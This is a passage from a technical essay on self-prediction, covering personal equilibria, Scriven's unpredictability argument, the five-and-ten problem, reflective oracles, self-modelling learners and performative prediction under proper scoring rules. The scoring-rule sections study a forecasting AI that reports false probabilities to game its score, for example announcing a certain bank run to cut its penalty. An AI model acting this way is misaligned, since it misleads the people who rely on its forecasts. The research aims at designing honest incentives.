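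Even when there is only one equilibrium, a small change in circumstances can move it a long way. In another of Kőszegi's examples, a person chooses how much to do for her long-term good, on a scale from 0 to a maximum. She aims for the level she expected, plus a small amount if she is in a good mood or minus a small amount if she is in a bad one, and gets as close to that as the scale allows. In a good mood, she would exceed any expectation below the maximum, so only a guess of the maximum comes true. In a bad mood, only a guess of 0 does. Her action varies continuously with her expectation, but stays so close to it that a slight change of mood moves the only correct guess from one end of the scale to the other.

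An equilibrium can also be guaranteed without randomising. Carassus and Rásonyi (2025), in *On the existence of personal equilibria*, study an investor who trades a risky asset over several periods. He compares his final wealth with a reference point drawn independently from the distribution of final wealth that his planned strategy would produce. A strategy is a personal equilibrium if it is his best response to the reference point it generates. He can hold any amount of the asset, and under their assumptions he has exactly one best position at each step, which varies continuously with what has happened so far, so he doesn't need to randomise. They use Schauder's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to spaces of functions, because a strategy has to specify a position after every possible history.

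Carassus and Rásonyi show that a preferred equilibrium exists too, though they don't know whether it is the only one. Their proof requires the investor's feelings about gains and losses to change smoothly at the point where he breaks even. Earlier work on simpler markets assumed an abrupt change there, with losses weighing more than gains, as they do for the shopper with the shoes. Carassus and Rásonyi leave that case for future research.

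## Can an agent work out its own choice before making it?

The player whose chance of doing A is 0.9 − 0.6p can write 0.5625 and be right, but only if she knows that formula, and few people know such a formula for themselves. An accurate prediction may exist that the agent can't find, because she has to work out what she'll do in the same few minutes, and with the same mind, that she needs for deciding. For some agents, any prediction they work out also changes what they do.

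### Scriven's proof

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some choices can't be predicted however much the predictor knows about the chooser. His *contrapredictive* chooser gets a bonus for doing something the predictor didn't foresee, and the bonus is larger than the difference between her best and worst options when he does foresee them. The contrary game meets this condition because each button pays $10 if she guessed it, and a mismatch adds $5. An extra $6 for pressing RIGHT makes the difference between the buttons larger than the $5 bonus, so the condition fails. This is why RIGHT became a true guess in that version.

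Scriven also assumes that the chooser knows all the information the predictor uses and has time to work out what it implies. If it implies that she'll choose LEFT, she works this out too and chooses RIGHT, which makes the prediction false. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all.

Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, because the contrary agent can work it out herself. As Scriven puts it, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Working out LEFT, remembering that she is contrary, and switching to RIGHT doesn't help him either, because she can copy that step and any number of further switches.

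Scriven argues that an agent could defy even a predictor who knew everything about her, and he supports this with an experiment on himself. Someone guesses aloud whether he'll turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have said. After he has defied ten guesses, there is only one chance in 1,024 that none of them matched. This is good evidence that he can defy a prediction he hears, but it doesn't show that he could work out an unspoken one in time, which his proof also requires.

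### How much calculation each side needs

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) attacks that assumption about time. The predictor's failure is interesting only if he can do enough calculation to finish his prediction and the chooser can do enough to copy it. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other can do. Scriven assumes that some pair of amounts is enough for both, an assumption Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

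Suppose the predictor needs 100 more steps than the chooser has, and the chooser needs 100 more than the predictor has. Then they can't both have enough. If each needed only 100 steps plus half of what the other has, 200 steps each would be enough. Scriven gives no reason to think real predictors and choosers are like the second case.

If only the predictor finishes his calculation, he is right, because the chooser never learns which prediction to defy. If he doesn't finish, he can only guess. For any chooser, some predictor can calculate enough to predict her, and for any predictor, some chooser can calculate enough to escape him. These two claims don't imply that a predictor and a chooser can both finish when calculating against each other, though it's easy to assume they do.

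Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept Scriven's premise that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations, and they take the strange conclusion it leads to as a reason to reject it. A stronger reason is that, in a deterministic world, a predictor who has complete data and finishes a flawless calculation predicts correctly, while a chooser who finishes copying that calculation makes the prediction wrong. They can't both finish, so Scriven's proof shows no special limit on what someone could know about a person.

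He could instead let the chooser calculate without limit, so that she doesn't have to choose until she has caught up with the predictor. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then calculate without limit too. Neither the chooser nor the predictor would ever stop, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Scriven only touches on the case where predictor and chooser are the same person, but the steps can be counted in the same way. She has to predict and choose using a single supply of steps. If her only method is to run through her own reasoning in full, she can't finish, because the run-through has to include itself. She may have a shortcut, though. Most people know that they'd take $10 over $5 without going through every thought that leads to that choice. A shortcut doesn't help the contrary chooser, because she would do the opposite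 of whatever she predicted.

### A box that flashes the other light

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a version without the race to finish. The device is a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red if someone enters the prediction "green", and green if they enter "red". A short, deterministic program could do this.

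The box could be connected to the intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knows the laws of a deterministic universe and the position and motion of every particle. The intelligence can take as long as it likes to make its prediction, but it has to reveal the prediction to the box. It should be right, because the past and the laws settle which light will flash, but it should also be wrong, because the box does the opposite of whatever it is told.

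Part of Ismael's answer is that determinism doesn't guarantee such a predictor could exist inside the universe. Determinism means that the *total* state of the world at one time, together with the laws, fixes what happens later. In Newton's physics, a list of facts about the past isn't enough unless you also know the list is complete, because a body missing from it could change the outcome. In relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some of the facts a predictor needs can't have reached it yet. What happens on Earth ten minutes from now may depend on what the Sun did five minutes ago, and sunlight takes about eight minutes to get here.

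This removes the guarantee, but it probably isn't the main source of the puzzle. A box in a well-shielded room depends on very little outside it, and a predictor who knew almost everything relevant would still fail. This is because, as the other part of Ismael's answer points out, the revealed prediction is one of the causes of the flash. The predictor therefore has to predict its own prediction first, and doing so gives it a reason to change that prediction. The box's response function swaps the two colours, so it has no fixed point.

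The past and the laws of physics still settle what happens, which is all determinism requires. The predictor may reveal "green" and the box then flash red, or the predictor may never finish. Neither outcome breaks a law of physics, because no law requires a revealed prediction to be true.

### Sealed predictions

If someone else feeds "green" to the box, and the predictor seals its own forecast in an envelope until the light has flashed, the predictor can write "red" and be right. The box and the laws are the same as before, but the forecast is no longer one of the causes of the flash. Sealing a forecast about a contrary person helps only if she can't work out what it says, and Scriven gave his chooser the ability to do that.

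Sealing the envelope doesn't make a player's own guess any easier to get right, because she remembers what she wrote. The seal would help only if she forgot it, like the person in Rabinowicz's example who bets on a future act. In the contrary game, forgetting would lower her average earnings from $15 to $12.50, because she would match the word in the envelope by accident half the time.

Ismael also considers asking a predictor about its own answer. If the question is "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?", either reply is false, as in the card game, but if the question is whether the answer is "yes", either reply is true. She thinks "What will I decide?" is like the second question for the person deciding, who can't answer it falsely because her answer is her decision. This is close to Joyce's view that beliefs about one's own decisions make themselves true. But an agent who answers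 this way is making her choice, not working it out in advance.

The physicist Seth Lloyd gives a different reason why people can't foresee their decisions, which Ismael discusses and rejects. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, so none can tell whether a decision-maker will ever decide. Nor can any general method predict decisions with less work than it takes to make them. Ismael replies that the amount of work is irrelevant, since a person could defy even an instant forecast. That is true of someone who wants to defy the forecast, but a person choosing between $5 and $10 normally doesn't, and one might expect an agent like her to predict its choice without trouble, given enough time to think.

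### Five dollars or ten

A simple program shows that it can have trouble anyway. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has access to its own code and to the code of its small universe, which pays it whatever it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of this form, with x greater than y:

If I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y.

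If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always finds one and takes the $5, even though the $10 bill is worth more.

The trouble starts with the word "if". In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the program doesn't take the $10, every sentence that begins "if I take $10" is true, whatever comes next. Let P be the sentence "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0." The argument then runs as follows:

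1. Suppose that P has a proof. The program eventually finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program took $5 and got $5. The second half is true because the program didn't take the $10. So P is true.
3. The program can go through steps 1 and 2 itself, since it has both pieces of code. It can therefore prove the sentence "If P has a proof, then P is true."
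4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. So P does have a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.

Step 4 is surprising because it involves a claim that seems modest: if a sentence has a proof, it's true. Löb's theorem implies that a system of this kind can prove that claim only for sentences it can prove outright.

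Every statement in the argument is true, including P, which works like a self-confirming guess about the action the program doesn't choose. The program concludes that taking the $10 bill would bring it nothing, so it doesn't take the bill, and this makes the conclusion true. More time to think doesn't help, because the proof is valid.

The program is a little contrived, since it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a fairer program, which looks for any proof of how much it would get for taking each bill, then takes the one that pays more. If it tries short proofs first, it soon proves that taking the $5 gets it $5 and taking the $10 gets it $10, so it takes the $10. But misleading proofs like that of P can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to analyse. If the universe computes the same payments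 in a complicated way, the straightforward proof becomes long and the program finds a misleading one first.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. If the program is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. If the program has a little doubt, the probability is defined but may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent then expects going right to be disastrous, because a damaged agent would do other crazy things too. Going left for that reason is a mistake, even if left happens to be the better path.

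People seem to avoid this trap. Someone who is sure she'll take the $10 may find it hard to imagine taking the $5, and conclude that she'd have to be blind to do it. That odd conclusion does no harm, because it's about the worse bill. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody has a good formal account of how an agent should think about an act it won't do, not to predict that intelligent machines will take the $5. Functional decision theory lacks such an account too.

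### Trying the other bill now and then

One remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent occasionally does something at random. Suppose that in one round out of 100, the program takes whichever bill it rates as worse. Before long it takes a $10 bill, gets $10, and corrects its mistake. After that, it earns an average of $9.95 a round instead of $10, because it keeps experimenting.

The program mustn't be able to foresee its experiments, or it could treat them as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that when the agent is too sure of what it will do, it does something else. For example, let p be the program's credence that it will take the $5, and suppose it takes the $5 whenever p is below 0.01 and the $10 otherwise. As with the player whose response jumped at 0.5, no value of p then matches the program's actual chance of taking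 the $5 unless the program randomises at the jump. Here, it would have to take the $5 with a chance of 1 percent when p is exactly 0.01.

A more serious problem is that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from its random acts. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. If the agent steals only as a rare random act, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think a single lapse worth punishing. But the agent would lose the job if its policy were to steal, so the random theft doesn't show it what would happen if it stole regularly.

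The same failure can occur in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills Box 2 according to what the agent usually does. An agent that usually takes only Box 2, but takes both at random once in 100 rounds, finds that taking both pays $1,001,000. If it switches to taking both, the predictor leaves Box 2 empty. When the agent occasionally tries taking only Box 2 again, it gets nothing, so its experience gives it no reason to switch back.

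### Reflective oracles

An agent may also be able to ask an oracle about its own behaviour instead of simulating it or proving things about it. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Normally, an oracle can't answer questions about programs that use it, because such a program could ask what it was about to do and then do the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that avoids this problem.

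Each question to the oracle names a program and a number p, and asks whether the chance that the program outputs 1 is greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the chance is greater than p and no if it's smaller. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose a program checks whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it's no.

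| Its chance of outputting 1 | Oracle's answer | What the program does | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.5 | Yes | Always outputs 0 | No |
| Less than 0.5 | No | Always outputs 1 | No |
| Exactly 0.5 | Yes or no, with equal chances | Outputs 1 half the time | Yes |

Only the last row is possible, so the oracle must answer this question as if by tossing a fair coin. If the program asked about 0.7 instead, its chance of outputting 1 would have to be 0.7, and the oracle would have to answer no 70 percent of the time. The player whose response jumped at 0.5 could also make her guess true by tossing a coin, but she had no reason to use a fair one, whereas the oracle's definition fixes its odds. Fallenstein and colleagues use an extension of Kakutani's theorem to prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for every program at once.

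An oracle that reported the exact chance of a program outputting 1 wouldn't work. A program could output 1 when its own reported chance was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so any number the oracle reported would be wrong. With yes-or-no questions, a program can still estimate its own chance by asking whether it is above 0.5, then above 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to an interval about a thousandth wide. But the program can't test whether its chance is exactly 0.5, so it can't switch its output abruptly at that point.

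A program may also run forever without giving an output. Suppose it outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) defines the oracle so that it treats the program's probability of outputting 1 as some fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle can therefore still answer in the case Lloyd worried about, where a decision never arrives, but any part of the number above 0.3 doesn't correspond to anything the program does.

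Fallenstein and colleagues also use the oracle to build an agent that chooses. Suppose getting $10 has a utility of 1 and getting $5 has a utility of 0.5. A helper program outputs 1 with the chance

(utility of taking the $10 − utility of taking the $5 + 1) / 2 = (1 − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

The agent asks the oracle whether this chance is greater than 0.5. The answer is yes, so the agent takes the $10. If the two acts were equally good, the chance would be exactly 0.5 and either answer would be fine. When several agents like this play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, and any randomness in those choices comes from the oracle.

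### What the oracle leaves open

This agent gets the five-and-ten problem right only because Fallenstein and colleagues assume it already has a program that works out what each act would lead to. Its formula needs the utility of each act, including the one it won't do. The program that took the $5 had to work out what each act would lead to itself, and it made its mistake at that step.

The oracle also gives a contrary agent only the probabilities of its actions. The program in the table can learn that it will output 1 half the time, but not what it will output next, so the oracle doesn't help a player who has to write LEFT or RIGHT.

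A matching agent has the opposite problem. Suppose a program asks an oracle whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it's no. The oracle is correct whether it always answers yes, always answers no, or answers by tossing a fair coin. The program learns what it will do, but the oracle's answer determines what that is. A player who always matched the prediction was in the same position, and could get $10 when $14 was available.

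No computer could run a reflective oracle exactly, and Demski and Garrabrant count the need for unlimited processing power among the main limitations of the approach. But in 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a program can approximate one. The program's answers converge on those of a reflective oracle, though nobody can tell at any moment how close they are. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the existence of such an approximation as the main reason for thinking that reflective oracles are an excellent way to model agents that are part of their own environment.

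### Learners that forecast themselves

Recent work applies these oracles to agents that learn about themselves from experience. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which plans its future actions by considering every environment a computer could simulate. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, that plans only its next action. It predicts its later actions by observing its own behavior and updating a weighted mixture of policies it might be following. Levi's view allows this, since he accepted that people can predict their later choices while making the present one.

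Such an agent can learn about itself only if the policy it follows is among those it considers. Catt and colleagues assumed this. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, used reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that meets this condition. The agent can therefore have consistent beliefs about its own future actions without first working out everything it will do. Wyeth and colleagues don't prove that the agent ends up choosing as well as AIXI. The argument for that needs a further technical condition, which nobody has shown to hold for any class of policies and environments.

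*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) objects that Self-AIXI models itself but still treats itself as separate from its environment. The paper proposes agents that predict themselves as part of the world they act in, using either reflective oracles or a new variant called a reflective universal inductor.

Wyeth and colleagues' results for games with several players require every player to use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues say this assumption is hard to justify. It is easier to accept when an agent forecasts only itself, because the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both its own actions and its surroundings.

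## Does a score lead the agent to write what it believes?

An agent that knows how it responds to its own guesses can work out which guess would come true, but it may write a different one even when it is scored on accuracy. The usual way to score forecasts is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters the highest expected score when they report the probability they believe. The proof that such a rule works assumes that the report can't affect the event, but a written guess about one's own action often affects that action.

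### Where the proof fails

Take the squared-error penalty. A forecaster reports a probability p for an event, then pays (1 − p)² dollars if the event happens and p² dollars if it doesn't. If the chance of the event is q, she expects to pay

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right measures her error. The second measures how hard the event is to predict, from 0 when the outcome is certain to 0.25 for a coin toss. When her report can't change q, she can't change the second term, so her best report is p = q.

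If q is f(p), she can also lower the second term by making the event more predictable. Suppose f(p) = 0.1 + 0.4p.

| Report | Chance of the act | Cost of the error | Cost of unpredictability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.002 | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| 1/6 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

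The self-confirming guess is 1/6, but her penalty is lowest if she writes 0. Writing 0 is wrong by a tenth, which costs her a cent, but it also makes the act rarer, which saves her almost five cents. So she writes that she certainly won't do it, even though she knows there is a one in ten chance that she will.

Now let the event be "the number you write is below 0.5", which is the card game with numbers instead of words. If she writes a number p below 0.5, the event happens and she pays (1 − p)² dollars, which is more than 25 cents. If she writes 0.5 or more, it doesn't happen and she pays p² dollars, which is at least 25 cents. No report is accurate, and the best one is 0.5, which costs her exactly 25 cents. A reader who knew only the scoring rule would think she wrote 0.5 because she was unsure, though she is certain that the event won't happen.

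### The report that scores best

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analyse the general problem of an expert, human or AI, whose forecast influences the outcome. For two outcomes and the squared-error penalty, their condition says that a report strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best one only if

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

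where f′(p) is the slope of the response function at p. The left-hand side is the error. It is zero only if the slope is zero or the report is exactly one half, so a self-confirming guess between 0 and 1 scores best only in those special cases. (In the table above the condition gives p = −0.5, which she can't write, so she stops at 0.)

Other smooth scoring rules replace p − ½ with a different expression, but none of them removes the problem. For every strictly proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues find a response function that has exactly one fixed point, but for which some other report scores better than the fixed point. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, if a smooth response function is drawn at random, the probability that the best report is a fixed point away from the edges is zero.

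The direction of the error depends on how the player's chance of acting changes with her guess. If the chance rises with the guess, she exaggerates, writing too low a number below one half and too high a number above it. If it falls, she writes a number too close to one half. The player whose chance of acting is 0.9 − 0.6p has a self-confirming guess of 0.5625, but she'd write about 0.545. The lower number raises her chance of acting to 0.573, a little further from even odds.

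Scores also favour some fixed points over others. In one of the examples of Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all come true. A true forecast has no error, and its penalty is p(1 − p), which is 24 cents at 0.6 and 9 cents at 0.1 or 0.9. The squared-error penalty therefore favours extreme fixed points. But a program that only minimised its penalty wouldn't choose any of the three. It would announce that a run was certain. The chance of a run would then be 94.6 percent, and its expected penalty only 5.4 cents.

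### How large the errors get

Under the squared-error penalty, the error of the best report is at most half the steepest slope of the response function, so a slope of 0.4 allows an error of up to 0.2. If the slope is always below 1, the distance from the best report to the fixed point is at most this error divided by (1 − slope), or 0.33 in this example. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, allows a smaller error of at most about 0.22 times the steepest slope.

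Oesterheld and colleagues tested these limits on cases where the event's probability rises linearly with the forecast. For each slope up to 0.5, the error can reach the bound, depending on where the fixed point is. Above 0.5, the squared-error penalty is always lowest at a report of 0 or 1. For example, if f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the honest report is 0.5 and costs 25 cents, while either extreme costs 20. As the slope approaches 1, the errors shrink again because the event's probability gets closer to the forecast, whatever the forecast is.

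They also generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes, and dropped 52 because the calculation took more than two minutes. The average error was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities. The average distance to the fixed point was 0.15. The error was only loosely related to the strength of the forecast's influence (a correlation of about 0.3) and depended more on the position of the fixed point. These are toy functions, so we can't infer much from the averages about the size of the errors in any real forecast, but they show that large errors can occur without a carefully chosen example.

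With two outcomes, a well-designed rule can make the error as small as one likes. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the penalty for a misreport grows exponentially with p. To keep the error below 0.01 for slopes up to 0.4, the penalty for a small misreport has to grow like e^(40p). The forecaster in the first table would then write 0.183, and the chance of the act would be 0.173. But a small misreport near 2/3 carries almost 800 times the penalty of the same misreport near 1/2. It would not be sensible to pay a human expert that way, and a program trained on such a score might learn to be accurate only at one end of the scale. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stakes must vary exponentially under any rule with equally good guarantees, so every such rule has this fault.

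When there are three or more outcomes and the forecast has only a small influence on which one occurs, the forecast's error is at least proportional to that influence under any proper scoring rule, however absurd.

### Matching a report to a fixed event

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing what counts as a good report. They call a forecast *performatively stable* if no other report would have a better expected score, given the event's probability once the forecast is out. In the first example, reporting 0 is unstable because the probability is then 0.1 and a report of 0.1 would have scored better, while reporting 1/6 is stable because the probability is then 1/6. Treutlein and Hudson prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

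They picture the forecaster as two modules. One chooses the report that scores best given the current belief about the event, and the other revises the belief to fit the report. The process can settle only at a fixed point. If each step is taken in full, this is the method of repeated announcement, which leads to 1/6 in the first example. In the bank example, the process ends at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above 0.6, so the starting point, not the score, determines the forecast.

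Whether a program ends up with the stable report or the best-scoring one depends on how it is trained. If each update adjusts the report to an outcome that has already happened, and ignores how the report helped to produce it, training leads towards fixed points. If the program instead tries out different reports and learns from their scores, it ends up writing 0, which scores best. Treutlein and Hudson prefer the first kind of training because its reports are honest and it doesn't steer between fixed points, though it may still settle on a bad one. Similarly, the price in a prediction market ends up near a fixed point if each trader is small, since no single trader can gain much by influencing the event.

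But a score doesn't lead an agent who wants the money to give a stable report. She knows that writing 0 would make the act less likely and save her four cents. Her report causes the change, so she should write 0 according to both causal and evidential decision theory. She would write 1/6 only if someone stopped her from using what she knows.

### Audits, rivals and repeated trials

Other proposals still assume that the forecaster wants the money, but change how she earns it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit. In the paper's *drift* model, an event has an initial probability, and the forecast moves that probability part of the way towards itself. If the initial probability is 1/6 and the forecast moves it 40 percent of the way, the result is the earlier response function, 0.1 + 0.4p. The larger a misreport is, the more likely an auditor is to catch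 it.

Suppose this probability is the square of the gap between the report and 1/6. A fine of $1 raises the best report from 0 to 0.056, and a fine of $10 raises it to 0.154, but no fine raises it to 1/6. Near the honest report, a lie of size d raises the expected fine in proportion to d² but lowers the penalty in proportion to d, so a small enough lie always leaves the agent better off. Chan proves that every strictly proper rule has this defect unless the original chance is 0, one half or 1.

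Chan's solution is to replace the score with a flat fee, leaving the audit as the only thing the forecaster's report can affect, so she reports the original chance. But an auditor who can tell how far a report is from the original chance must already know a lot about that chance. Chan also concedes that it's unclear how to fine an algorithm.

Chan also has a different idea of honesty from Oesterheld and colleagues. In a second model, extreme forecasts push the chance towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If the candidate's original chance of winning is 0.8, publishing 0.8 lowers it to 0.692. Chan's flat fee would still lead the forecaster to publish 0.8, although that figure was correct only before it was published.

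Another approach is to ask for forecasts of what would follow each possible response. Suppose a manager wants a sale and can choose A, which succeeds half the time, or B, which succeeds a quarter of the time. If the forecaster tells the truth, the manager picks A and the forecaster's expected penalty is 25 cents. If she says that A succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the manager picks B, whose result is easier to predict, and her expected penalty falls to about 19 cents. Her false forecast about A is never tested because the manager doesn't choose A.

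*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids this by having the manager hire at least two forecasters and pay each one her own score minus the average of the others' scores. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the manager towards a predictable option, because that raises everyone's score equally. Hudson proves that if the manager judges each option by its most favourable forecast, then in equilibrium he takes the best option, and the forecasts for that option are honest.

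In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) keep a single forecaster and prove that ordinary proper rules generally fail even for conditional forecasts. They offer two remedies. The first rewards the forecaster according to how well the manager does, plus a proper score that is always too small to make a worse option attractive to her. The second removes the term q(1 − q), which causes the problem, from the penalty.

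The second remedy needs at least two trials under the same forecast. Write y₁ and y₂ for the results, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. With two trials, their formula reduces to

penalty = (p − y₁)(p − y₂)

If the trials are independent and each has chance q, the expected penalty is (p − q)², which is zero only when the report is true, meaning p = q. In the first example, a forecaster who wrote 0 would expect to pay one cent, and one who wrote 1/6 would expect to pay nothing. This works for an event that simply responds to the forecast, provided a true report exists.

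### When accuracy itself is the goal

Some philosophers hold that accuracy is what makes credences good, whether or not anyone is rewarded for it. In *accuracy-first epistemology*, they measure how far a person's credences are from the truth with scores like the squared-error penalty, and try to derive the rules of rational belief from the goal of accuracy. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) describes the field's best-known argument, which supports the rule that credences should be *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in a proposition and 1 in its negation. These add up to 1.5 rather than 1. The nearest coherent pair, 0.25 and 0.75, is more accurate whether the proposition is true (a total penalty of 1.125 instead of 1.25) or false (0.125 instead of 0.25).

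In 2013 Hilary Greaves asked what this approach recommends when a belief affects its own truth. In one of her cases, Alice is up for promotion and her insecure boss prefers modest candidates, so if her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. In another, Bob is about to leap over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. In her most troubling case, Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and several more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. Each of them has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out, where x is Emily's credence that the first child is there.

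Suppose there are ten other children who might come out. If Emily believes what she sees, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, and her best credences still have a total penalty of 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten will certainly come out. She can then be right about all ten and wrong only about the child in front of her, for a total penalty of 1. So accuracy seems to require her to deny what she plainly sees. Her belief causes the children's behaviour, so causal and evidential versions of the theory agree on this.

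Michael Caie argued in the same year that accuracy can even favour incoherent credences. In his example, a proposition q is true exactly if the agent's credence in q is below 0.5. The best coherent credences are 0.5 in q and 0.5 in not-q, with a total penalty of 0.5. But a credence of 0.5 in q makes not-q true, so the agent would do better to keep that credence and be certain of not-q. Her total penalty would then be 0.25, and her credences would add up to 1.5.

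The coherence argument ruled out these same credences, and both calculations are correct. The pair 0.25 and 0.75 is more accurate if q stays false. But if the agent adopted a credence of 0.25 in q, q would become true, and her penalty would rise to 1.125.

Caie's result doesn't depend on the sudden switch at 0.5. Suppose an agent's chance of acting is f(x) = 0.1 + 0.4x, where x is her credence that she'll act. Her most accurate credences are 0 that she'll act and 0.9 that she won't, which add up to 0.9. For any f, her best credence that she won't act is 1 − f(x), so her most accurate pair is coherent only if x is a fixed point of f. The failure that Oesterheld and colleagues found for a single report therefore makes her credences incoherent when she also has a credence in the negation.

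Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein replied in 2019 that these arguments confuse a state of belief with the act of getting into it. We can judge an act by its consequences, including its effects on the world. But beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and changing the world to fit them doesn't make them better. On their view, Emily should judge her credences against the world as it is, and so believe that the child she sees is there.

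This is close to performative stability. The table compares two kinds of credence. The first kind minimises the squared-error penalty, taking into account how holding the credence changes the world. The second kind minimises the penalty if we hold the world fixed as it is once the agent has that credence.

| Case | Best if effects count | Best against the world as it then is |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
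| Leap | 0 or 1 | Any credence |
| Children | 0 for the first child, 1 for the others | 1 for the first child, 1/2 for the others |
| Caie's proposition | 0.5 in q, 1 in not-q | None |

The right-hand column gives the sensible answer about the children, but it lets Bob believe anything and gives no answer for Caie's agent. It also changes what accuracy-first epistemology can claim, since an agent who follows it sometimes ends up with less accurate beliefs than she could have had. Konek and Levinstein can accept that because they never took the aim to be maximizing accuracy by any means.

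Their distinction doesn't ensure that written guesses match beliefs, though, because writing a number is an act, and a payment is a good reason to do it. Emily should therefore write down the numbers that earn her the payment, whatever she should believe.

### If the agent also chooses the act

So far the response function has been given. But a player who controls her act can choose how it depends on her guess. If she cares only about the penalty, she is playing the matching game again, where a true guess shows only which plan she picked. A response like 0.1 + 0.4p makes sense for her only if habit or mood partly determines her act, or if she also cares about the act for other reasons.

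In *Predicting Own Action* (2014), Oka, Todo and colleagues study an agent who has reasons to act besides the score. A worker predicts when she'll photograph a certain place tomorrow. She can choose what to do when the time comes, but the value of going depends on an outside event whose outcome she doesn't yet know. They prove that a payment scheme leads her to declare her prediction truthfully if and only if it uses a strictly proper scoring rule, provided that she can find her best declaration and her beliefs about the event are correct.

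Both this and what Oesterheld and colleagues found can be right, although they look like opposites, as an example with the same response function shows. Suppose the trip will be worth somewhere between −$3.50 and $1.50 to the worker, with every value equally likely, and she'll learn the value tomorrow. Today she writes p, her guess at the chance that she'll go. Going will cost her (1 − p)² dollars and staying will cost her p² dollars, so she'll go if the trip is worth more than the difference, 1 − 2p. The chance that she'll go is therefore 0.1 + 0.4p.

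| Guess | Chance that she goes | Average gain from going | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 12.5 cents | 10.0 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 1/6 | 0.167 | 18.1 cents | 13.9 cents | 4.2 cents |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 22.5 cents | 25.0 cents | −2.5 cents |

She writes 1/6. Writing 0 would still reduce the penalty, but it would also make her skip trips that were worth taking. If she guessed slightly lower, she would change her mind only about trips where she was almost indifferent between going and staying, so she would gain practically nothing from the change. That leaves only the error in her guess, which she does best to remove. The expert in the bank example has no stake in the event apart from the score, so nothing offsets the gain from making the event more predictable.

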